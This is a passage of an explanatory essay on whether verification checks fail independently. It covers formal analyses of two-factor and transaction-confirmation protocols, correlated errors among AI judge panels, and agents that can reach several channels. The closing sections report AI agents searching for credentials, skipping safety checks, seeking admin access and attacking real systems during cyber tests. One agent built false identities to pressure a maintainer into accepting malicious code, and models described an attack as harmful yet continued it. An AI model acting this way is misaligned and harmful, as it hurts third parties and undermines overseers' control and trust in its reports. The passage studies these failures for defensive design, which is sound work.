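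This probability is more reliable than the miss rates of fraud checks. A fraudster can raise a check's miss rate by choosing hard cases, but the attacker here cannot affect the random numbers that the honest computers pick.

Repeated attempts do matter. If the attacker can involve the supplier in Q₁ runs of the protocol and the company in Q₂, the chance of success is at most about

Q₁ × Q₂ × 2⁻ᵏ.

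With 15 bits and three runs on each side, this is 9/32,768, or about 0.03%. Vaudenay compares this with a thief's chance of guessing a bank card's four-digit PIN in three tries. For a network of about a million devices that each run the protocol up to about 1,000 times, Vaudenay recommends 50 bits, which keeps the chance that a particular user ever accepts a forged message to about 1 in 1,000.

None of this helps if people don't compare the strings. Suppose that the company's employee says "yes, that matches" without looking on 5% of calls. An attacker with one attempt then succeeds with probability

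0.05 + 0.95 × 2⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.05003.

Using 50 bits instead of 15 would lower this by only 0.003 percentage points, and the employee might be less willing to compare a longer string.

Security can also depend on the kind of second channel. An earlier, simpler protocol, MANA I, uses strings of 16 to 20 bits, but Vaudenay shows that it needs a stronger channel, such as one on which the sender can tell that the recipient is listening. The same comparison can therefore be secure in a phone conversation but insecure over voicemail, where the sender can't tell whether anyone is listening.

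Even a perfect comparison shows only that the document is the one the supplier sent, so it can't stop a dishonest bookkeeper at the supplier. The proof also assumes that the company recognises the supplier's voice, which was a safer assumption in 2005 than it is now that software can imitate voices.

### When the computer is untrusted

Vaudenay's proof assumes that the computers at both ends are honest. In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) ask what a person can do if an attacker controls their computer.

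The model has four participants: a person, an untrusted computer, a trusted device and a remote server, such as a bank's. The person, the device and the server are honest. The person can send, receive and compare messages and make up random values, but can't encrypt anything without help. The person and the server have no direct link. Any links among the honest participants are secure, and every link to the computer is insecure.

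Basin and colleagues worked out which links secure communication requires. If the person and the device can't communicate in either direction, no protocol works unless the person and the server already share secrets. Which other links are needed depends on what the person wants to send.

- **Any message, kept secret.** The person must be able to enter the message into the device, and there must be a route from the device to the server. The route can go through the untrusted computer, because the device can encrypt the message first.
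- **Any message, protected only against changes.** The person doesn't have to be able to enter anything into the device. It is enough that the person and the device have a link in at least one direction, that the device can both receive and send something, and that some route leads from the person to the server.
- **A message from a list agreed in advance.** A printed sheet can be the trusted device. In some internet voting systems, each voter gets a private sheet with a random code for every candidate. The voter types a code, and the computer can't tell which candidate it stands for.

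The second case fits payments well, since the computer may know the account number as long as it can't change it. In an example from Basin and colleagues, the user has a device with a small screen and no keypad. The user types the message into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the message and a code, which it calculates from the message and a secret key it shares with the server. If the displayed message is right, the user types the code into the computer. The computer can't calculate a valid code for a different message because it doesn't have the key.

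These results help rule out designs that can't work, however clever the rest of the protocol is. For the designs that could work, the difficulty is finding a trustworthy device. A manager's phone may not be trustworthy if it also opens the company's mailbox and runs other software that could interfere with the approval app.

### Authenticating a person and authenticating a message

A server can correctly establish who logged in and still be wrong about who sent the next command. The user may have left the desk, or an infected computer may have changed the command. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) therefore distinguishes entity authentication from message authentication. With entity authentication, the server can be sure that the person recently took part in the protocol. With message authentication, it can be sure that the person sent this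 particular message.

They tested both properties with several kinds of user. An infallible user follows the protocol exactly. An untrained user may do anything, including whatever the attacker asks. Users between these extremes don't know the protocol but follow a simple rule, such as typing their password only on their own device.

In one protocol, the device displays a transaction and the user presses OK. Basin and colleagues proved that this protocol provides message authentication for an infallible user. It fails for an untrained user, who may press OK without reading. They then replaced the OK button with a code that appears beside the transaction, which the user must type in. This version also fails for an untrained user, who may copy the code and ignore the transaction, but it works for anyone who follows one rule and compares the displayed transaction with the one they meant to make.

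The same rule doesn't fix the version with the OK button, because someone can press OK without looking at anything. The protocol needs both the code, which makes users look at the screen, and the rule, which makes them check what is on it.

Some methods can't authenticate a message even if the user makes no mistakes. Sound-Proof has the user's phone and computer record the background noise and checks that the recordings match. A match can show that the phone is near the computer, but it is no evidence that the phone's owner agreed to a transaction.

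### Copied codes and taps

*An extensive formal analysis of multi-factor authentication protocols* (Jacomme and Kremer, 2018) compares versions of Google's two-step login with one another and with security keys. It represents each device as a set of interfaces, the places where information enters or leaves the device. A computer's interfaces are its USB ports (including the keyboard), its screen and its encrypted internet connections. An attacker may be able to only read an interface, or both read and write to it. The analysis doesn't depend on how the attacker got this access, so it covers many kinds of malware at once.

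The user's mistakes may also help the attacker. Users may log in to a fake website (phishing) or approve a prompt without comparing what it displays with what they expect.

The formal analyses check a stricter property than entity authentication. Every login that the server accepts must match a separate login that the user started, of the same kind and on the same computer. The analyses assume that the attacker already has the password, since otherwise a second factor would be unnecessary. They also assume that setup is safe. A user may fall for a fake website later, but not while registering a security key or logging in for the first time on a computer that the service will remember. The stated reason is that no protocol could guarantee anything without this assumption.

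Jacomme and Kremer combined these conditions into 6,172 scenarios and analyzed them all in eight minutes with ProVerif, a program that searches for violations and can also prove that none exist.

The simplest version, in which the user taps "yes" on a phone prompt that shows no other information, failed even when no device was infected and the user made no mistake. An attacker needed only the password and some control over the network. The table shows the results for three better versions. "Login details" are facts the phone displays about the computer logging in, such as its location and model.

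| What goes wrong, besides the stolen password | Copied code | Tap with login details | Copied code with login details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| User visits a fake website | Violated | Holds | Holds |
| User doesn't compare | Holds | Violated | Holds |
| Attacker imitates the login details | Holds | Violated | Holds |
| Attacker records the keyboard | Violated | Holds | Holds |
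| Attacker reads messages sent to the phone | Violated | Holds | Violated |
| User visits a fake website and doesn't compare | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A copied code protects inattentive users, because a login can't succeed until someone has copied the code. But it fails against phishing, because the code doesn't identify which login it is for. The tap can protect a user who visits a fake website, because the details show that the login comes from an unfamiliar computer, but only if the user reads them.

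Google didn't offer the last version in the table. Jacomme and Kremer proposed it, and it shows what combining two different protections can achieve. Given the stolen password, phishing is enough to defeat a copied code, and inattention is enough to defeat a tap. Each is a minimal cut set with one member. To defeat the combination, the attacker needs both. (Reading the phone's messages is still enough by itself, because the code arrives there.)

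The two mistakes may often occur together, though, because a user who trusts a fake website is less likely to check anything else. Jacomme and Kremer's analysis shows which combinations of failures are dangerous, but not how likely they are.

Google also had a version in which the computer displays a two-digit number and the user picks the matching number from three on the phone. This version also displayed the login details, and in the ProVerif analysis it withstood phishing and inattention when each occurred alone. But ProVerif treats random numbers as impossible to guess, and Jacomme and Kremer point out that an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing a two-digit number. Delaune, Kremer and Robin (2017), in *Formal verification of protocols based on short authenticated strings*, proposed a model that includes an attacker's ability to guess short strings.

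Security keys did better against phishing, even when the user was also inattentive or the attacker imitated the login details, but they did worse on an infected computer. A USB key depends on the computer to pass on the right request and has no screen that could reveal a wrong one, so the property failed when malware fully controlled the USB ports. In the same scenario, the best phone-based version still protected every login that used the second factor, because the phone doesn't depend on the computer.

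Jacomme and Kremer (2021) published an extended version of the study under the same title. They report reproducing the attacks in a laboratory and propose a further extension of Google's login that does better in several scenarios.

Two correct analyses can seem to disagree because they check different properties. Basin and colleagues proved that Google's copied codes provide entity authentication for untrained users, even on a computer the attacker controls. Jacomme and Kremer found that malware that only records the keyboard is enough to violate the property they checked. If the user and an attacker both try to log in and only the attacker succeeds, entity authentication holds because the user took part, but the login the server accepted was not the user's. Readers who see a protocol described as "formally verified" therefore need to know which property the researchers verified.

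### Binding a confirmation to an action

Jacomme and Kremer also found that none of Google's versions authenticated the action the user was approving. A user might think they were confirming a single login when they were actually telling the service to trust the computer, so that later logins from it would need no second factor. The same confirmation could also be for a password reset.

Their repair was to display the action on the phone along with the login details. When they ran the analysis again, the new versions were secure in every scenario where the only violation had been a swap of one action for another. For example, when malware could alter what the user typed on a borrowed computer, a copied code with login details did not protect the user against an unwanted "trust this computer", but adding the action to the display did.

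Displaying the action helps only users who read it. It also leaves the server to assume that the phone displayed the right text. The standard that Feng and colleagues studied has an optional feature, transaction confirmation, that closes part of this gap:

1. The server sends the text of the transaction to the user's device.
2. The device displays the text on a secure screen, and the user confirms it.
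3. The device calculates a fingerprint of the text and includes it in what it signs with the user's private key.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the text it sent.

This binds the approval to one transaction, as dynamic linking does in the European payment rules. The secure screen is an assumption, like the second channel in Vaudenay's protocol. If an attacker controls the screen, the user may read one transaction and sign another.

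### Italy's identity card

*Formal modelling and verifying eIDAS multi-factor authentication with interface-based threat analysis* (Paier, Van Eeden and Miculan, 2026) applies Jacomme and Kremer's method to Italy's electronic identity card, which citizens use to log in to public services. The card has three levels of login. Level 1 needs only a username and password. Level 2 adds the user's phone, through a texted code, a prompt in an app or a QR code that the app scans. Level 3 needs the PIN and the card itself, read by a phone or by a card reader attached to a computer.

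The system has 14 information flows, and an attacker might be able to read each one, write to it, do both or do neither. That gives 4¹⁴ combinations, or about 268 million. Paier and colleagues reduced this number to 3,321, because each type of login uses only some of the interfaces and some kinds of access imply others. Considering each case with and without phishing doubles the number to 6,642. The program could skip many of these, because a protocol that fails against a weak attacker also fails against a stronger one.

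The most serious problem was in the app prompt. An attacker who had only a Level 1 username and password could, in certain circumstances, get a Level 2 login without compromising any device or connection. Users could not tell from the prompt whether it was for their own login or someone else's. Paier and colleagues confirmed the attack in practice on one of their own accounts. They informed Italy's national cybersecurity agency and are helping to improve the system.

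The proposed repair is a session code that appears on both the computer and the phone. The user approves only if the codes match. The table compares the original prompt and the repaired one with three other methods.

| What goes wrong | Texted code | App prompt | Prompt with session code | QR code | Card with reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device or connection compromised | Holds | Violated | Holds | Holds | Holds |
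| Attacker sees the computer's screen | Violated | Violated | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Attacker records the keyboard | Violated | Violated | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Attacker controls the computer's screen | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Holds |
| User visits a fake website | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Holds |
| Attacker controls keyboard input | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

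With a session code, the prompt meets the same standard as the QR code, but the property fails again if the user doesn't compare the codes. Paier and colleagues suggest having the user pick the right code from a grid, to make it harder to approve without looking. The session code doesn't stop phishing, because the session may belong to the attacker.

They also proposed a small change to the login page, which displayed the texted code as the user typed it, so anyone who could see the screen could read it. Hiding the digits, as websites do with passwords, fixed this. The same change helped the version of Level 3 that uses a phone to read the card.

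In one scenario, ProVerif could neither prove that the repaired prompt was secure nor find a complete violation. Paier and colleagues examined the scenario by hand, adjusted the model slightly and found a real weakness that arises when an attacker controls the phone's touchscreen input. A company therefore has reason to investigate an inconclusive result rather than treat it as a pass.

Users of the Italian card can't turn off texted codes, even after registering the app, so an attacker can still use that weaker route. Registering a phone for QR codes also relies on something similar to a texted code.

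### Approving an agent's request

In the payment example, the AI agent can take the place of the untrusted computer. It stands between the manager and the payment system and writes the summary the manager reads.

The company could then apply the same repairs. The payment system, not the agent, would send the account number, the amount and the proposed action to the manager's phone. The manager's signature would cover all three.

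Including the action matters because some approvals have lasting effects. Replacing the supplier's bank details on file affects every later payment, much as marking a computer as trusted affects every later login from it. An option to "always allow" a certain kind of request from an agent raises the same problem, and the manager should be able to see that they are granting that lasting permission.

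These analyses mostly assume that the user wants to do something, such as log in or send money, and can recognise a request that differs from it. Basin and colleagues suppose that users might write the details of a transaction on paper first. The assumption transfers badly here, because the agent starts the request and the manager may see the supplier's new account number for the first time on the phone. Even an infallible manager then has nothing to compare it with. If an employee had already obtained the number by calling the supplier, the manager could compare the two.

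The models also leave out a good deal that matters in practice:

- **How likely failures are, and whether they go together.** An analysis may find that an attacker needs to read the keyboard and also control the phone. It can't show whether one piece of malware could do both.
- **Enrolment and recovery.** Paier and colleagues call these procedures "often-vulnerable" but couldn't analyse them for the Italian card, because there is no public description of how they work. A help desk that can register a new phone for a caller is outside the model.
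- **Persuasion.** If a fraudster talks an employee into making a payment, as happened at Arup, no property in these analyses fails, because the employee did intend to make it.
- **Flaws in the software.** ProVerif assumes perfect encryption and programs that follow the protocol exactly. Paier and colleagues regard a proof of this kind as necessary for security but not sufficient.

These models also represent attention crudely, since in each scenario users either compare or they don't. An agent can easily produce two hundred requests a day, and a real manager would probably compare less carefully when approving that many than when approving two.

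## Whether AI checkers fail independently

A company that receives more requests than a manager can read carefully could have AI models check them instead. Models don't get tired, and adding more of them costs little. Researchers use the term "judge" for a model that evaluates a statement or another model's work, and they often combine several judges into a panel that decides by majority vote. An extra judge helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the others.

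### The effective number of votes

Survey researchers have a similar problem. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing four of them is less informative than interviewing four strangers.

Suppose that n judges are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, their average has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

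For independent judges this is just σ²/n. A correlated panel is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent judges, called the effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, this gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

At a correlation of 0.391, the second judge raises the effective number of independent votes from 1 to 1.44, and the ninth raises it from 2.14 to 2.18. An unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

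The effective number of votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap. It doesn't measure their accuracy or give their joint miss rate, which is what matters when a payment has to pass every check. If two models each miss 5% of frauds and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the earlier formula for correlated failures implies that about 2.1% of frauds get past both. The second model then catches 58% of the frauds that the first one misses, compared with 95% if their errors were independent.

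### Nine models and a thousand items

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is a little like checking a claim against a document. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer.

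On the main dataset, each of the nine models was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items. If their errors were independent, multiplying their error rates would give about 0.04 items in 1,000 that all nine got wrong, and Kohli also expected fewer than one. All nine were actually wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing to it. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. (A company couldn't fully exploit this, because it would need the right answers to find out which model was best.)

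The result didn't depend much on how Kohli asked the question. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

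Hard cases explain little of the gap between 72% and 94% if difficulty is measured by how much human annotators disagreed. Kohli's simulation divided the items into three groups by this measure, which accounted for 6.8% of the gap. Ten groups accounted for 13.5%. But items that people find easy can still be hard for models, so hard cases could still explain the gap in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, where difficulty means how often the programs themselves fail.

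Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure can look just like successful corroboration, and it suggests treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible red flag. Kohli's results support only a weaker version of this advice. The panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest, so agreement was still a good sign, though a much weaker one than agreement among nine independent judges would have been.

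### More capable models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered a much larger set of models, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, plus 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. When two models on the 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers.

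This percentage suggests that the models' mistakes have common origins, but it isn't a correlation and can't go into the formula for effective votes, because it doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing models from different companies therefore may not provide independent opinions.

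Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions made only a slight difference. Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A model that resembles the agent it checks may therefore be too lenient.

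Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows what causes the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model acted as a judge and chose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The table compares these frontier models (the most capable at the time) with smaller models that anyone can download.

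| Panel | Average accuracy | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies together provide the equivalent of fewer than one and a half independent votes, but they are the most accurate panel. A company that chose its judges only by the effective number of votes would pick a less accurate panel.

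In the mixed panel, the errors of frontier and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Based on the average figures, two frontier models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of the pairs, and a frontier model and a small one on about 4.8%. The small model is therefore the better second checker here, even though it makes three times as many errors. However, a frontier model and a small one would give different answers about 35% of the time, compared with 11% for two frontier models, and somebody would have to resolve those cases.

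### When every model is wrong

The average correlation between pairs of checks doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose that three checks each miss half of all frauds and that any two of them are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three might still miss a quarter of frauds, an eighth or none, depending on how often the third check misses a fraud that the first two missed.

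Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those. That rate is about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, though with only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

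### What counts as a different model

A company can try to reduce the overlap by varying the judges. The cheapest way is to ask the same model several times, but *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers from the same model were strongly correlated in every setting it examined.

As with generated code, varying the model helps more than varying the instructions. In Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, a team at Amazon had models check whether the text of a product listing supported a stated fact, such as the product's colour. They used seven models, each from a different family, with three sets of instructions per model, which made 21 judge configurations. The average correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth

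21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) ≈ 2.6 votes.

Configurations from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. Three models with one set of instructions each were right 91.8% of the time on average, and one model with three sets was right 89.9% of the time.

Since each family had only one model, the figure of 0.53 describes one model answering under different instructions. It doesn't show that two models from one company are much more alike than two from different companies. Kohli found that the difference was small, and that the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, at 0.60.

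Even a real fall in correlation may not reduce joint errors by much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims. They mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, choosing the second model from a different family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

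A lower correlation between two models' errors doesn't change the product of their individual error rates, and a less accurate partner can cancel out the benefit. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, varying far more than it did across families. On average, the second model disagreed with the better one on only about 40% of the better one's mistakes.

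### Panels can still be useful

Panels can still be more accurate than their average member. Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member. The Amazon panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best configuration and 88.0% for an average one, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

The panel's lead over the best configuration may be somewhat exaggerated. A program had assigned the dataset's original labels, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did in 89% of cases. An expert audited 400 of these labels and found that 3% were wrong. Each mistake counted in the panel's favour and against any judge that had correctly disagreed.

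The same audit found no mistakes among 100 unanimous cases, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Even 3% is much lower than the 9.1% in Kohli's main test, probably because a product listing usually gives a clearer answer than a pair of ambiguous sentences. How reliable a unanimous vote is therefore depends on the task.

A company with one AI checker may well benefit from adding a few more, though it might benefit more from spending the money on a phone call to the supplier.

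### Benchmarks are not frauds

None of these studies tested whether models recognise fraudulent payment requests, so the correlations they found might not apply to that task. Some of the shared errors might be correct answers, because a mistake in the answer key makes every model that answers the question correctly look wrong.

Errors in the answer keys don't seem to explain most of the overlap in models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on estimation questions and found that they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference answers, the average correlation in their main panel moved only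 from 0.208 to 0.226.

A more serious problem is that benchmarks differ from fraud. The Amazon task is perhaps the closest to checking an agent's claims, since the judges compared a statement with a product listing, but nobody wrote those listings to deceive them. Even so, the panel accepted 235 statements that the listings didn't support, or about 3.5% of all the unsupported ones. In one case, it accepted the statement that a wall clock had no alarm, though the listing didn't mention an alarm.

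Models might share fewer errors on ordinary fraud, much of which is crude, and more on fraud designed to fool them, especially if the fraudster can practise on a similar model. A low correlation in past cases would be little reassurance. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that affected only some of their ten judges, by changing which answers counted as right. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, because the judges no longer all failed together. But enough of them still did to change the result of the vote, and even when at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, the majority was right only 79% of the time.

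A company therefore shouldn't use 0.391 as the correlation for payment fraud in its own calculations. But it has even less reason to assume a correlation of zero, as it would by multiplying the miss rates.

### Do people do better?

People share blind spots too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities made the same geometric mistakes, so replacing a model with a person doesn't guarantee independence.

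Kohli found that a group of ten human annotators was worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across the three datasets, while the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5.

This comparison probably makes people's errors look more independent than they are. The right answer was whatever most of the annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The models' answers played no part in setting the right answer. Kohli also drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, which treats the annotators as interchangeable and unconnected. Two managers with the same training who read the same summary might share many more errors.

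The stronger reason to include a person is that people and models may fail on different cases. Kohli's comparison measures how much people overlap with other people and models with other models, but it doesn't test this because it leaves out how much the two groups overlap. If the manager and the model both judge the supplier's e-mail by how professional it looks, the manager may add little. But a manager who knows that the supplier's owner retired last month has information that a model can't get from the e-mail.

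### Agents that check less in a team

Testing judges separately also misses any effect they have on one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents that all ran on the same model. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work into eight parts.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost under $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, and teams of agents tended to sacrifice patient safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about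 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Shared training can't explain these gaps, because the single agents and the teams used the same models. Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record what the agents did. The teams tested the finished program on real data less often than the single agents did, so they found fewer dangerous mistakes, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Some agents noticed a problem but treated it as somebody else's job.

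Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours account for about 84% of the gap, although this kind of analysis can't prove they caused it.

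Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers didn't reliably help. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone, and told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the entire program, with the power to change any part of it, and to give everyone the safety requirements in writing.

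It isn't clear that the agents checked less because others were present. Each coder was assigned only one part of the program, so it was partly following instructions when it left the rest alone. The explanation also worked less well on a second task, recommending news articles. The gaps there were between 3 and 17 points, and the agents' checking behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models were versions of Claude.

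Still, companies divide up checks in much the same way, and the effect on the arithmetic could be large. Suppose that each of the three payment checks misses 5% of frauds when it works alone, but 15% when it is one of three. Even if their failures are statistically independent, together they miss

0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.0034,

or about 1 fraud in 300 instead of 1 in 8,000. Tests of each check on its own would give the right miss rates for the wrong situation.

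In the payment example, the second model only has to judge whether the e-mail is genuine. It could do this exactly as instructed without checking whether anyone had called the supplier.

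## When one AI system reaches several channels

Two checks that use different models and devices can still fail together if the same AI agent can influence both. A company may give the agent access to several channels, the agent may write what the other checkers read, or it may be skilled enough to enter systems that nobody gave it access to.

### Access that a company gives

An accounts-payable agent has to read the mailbox that receives invoices. Suppose the company also gives it a browser for downloading bank statements. The browser has saved the bank password, and the bank e-mails a one-time code to the same mailbox at each login. The agent now holds both factors, so it alone forms a new minimal cut set for the account, although an outside fraudster still needs both the password and access to the mailbox.

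An agent can become able to log in on its own without anyone deciding to allow it. One employee may give it access to the mailbox and another to the browser, each for a good reason. A similar problem arises if the agent can read the manager's messages, where approval codes arrive, or edit the log of calls to suppliers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, gives examples adapted from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. One agent got an authentication error and began searching settings and files for other credentials. Another had an operation fail a safety check, then retried it with an option that skipped the check. Both agents were trying to finish their tasks, and nobody had attacked them.

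The published examples show why a company should count every credential an agent can reach, including those its task doesn't need, though none of them involves an agent completing both factors of a login. Agents can also try to get more access than anyone asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where the request was for read-only access to billing, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated checker stopped it.

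### Access that a model takes

Skill at breaking into systems can make well-separated channels fail together. Suppose that 1 model in 20 can enter any given system 90% of the time, and the others never can. A randomly chosen model then has a 4.5% chance of entering each of two systems. Independence would predict that it enters both 0.2% of the time, but the real figure is

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04,

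or about 4%, which is 20 times as high. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result about hard cases again, except that here the attackers vary instead of the cases.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that current models have some of this skill. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. All four happened during tests in which a model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so one mistake both removed a barrier and made that statement false.

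In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository and got into a security company's database. Anthropic found recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases. The tests ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models.

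In a similar case at another developer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and compromised accounts at four other services, according to TechSpot. This shows broad reach, but it doesn't show that the models could defeat five checks on one decision.

A case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents a similar challenge 122 times in July 2026, this time deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

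In one incident, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that one account posed as a user who had reviewed the code separately and found it helpful. Sinan Can Demir, a student who did not work on the project, warned the maintainer, who rejected the code.

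This incident is the closest of these to an AI system defeating several verification channels on its own initiative, but the attempt failed. The system sought only one approval, from one person, by controlling what looked like several people's opinions.

Successful cases may have gone unnoticed. AISI caught this one after the fact, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Anthropic found three of its own incidents in July by searching about 141,000 test runs, but that search missed the fourth. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

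### Evidence that the agent writes

Demir began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts replied, not realising that an AI agent had written both replies. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. Claude comes from the same developer as the agent, but the check still worked, probably because it examined what the code did rather than what the two accounts wrote about it.

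A manager who asks an agent for evidence can make a similar mistake. Suppose the agent claims that the supplier has confirmed the new account, and supports this with a log entry for the call, a summary of the conversation and a final report. If the agent wrote the summary and the report and can edit the log, the three documents are one source. If the agent confuses two suppliers in 5% of cases, all three documents can be wrong in the same 5%, so their agreement shows only that the agent is consistent.

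An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is also a claim. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had given this explanation in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied only on the models' word.

To test the explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information that the model had received from its tools during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised this for only about 1% of its actions. The copies differed from the original only in lacking its earlier reasoning, so hiding an agent's account from a checker can help even when both are the same model.

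Asking the agent directly isn't a dependable check either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in a simulation and gradually added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person. As this information increased, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that the attack would harm someone and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. After the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

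Five of the six other models often showed the same inconsistency, though the size of the gap depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. Even a correct answer to a question about harm can therefore be poor evidence of what a model will do.

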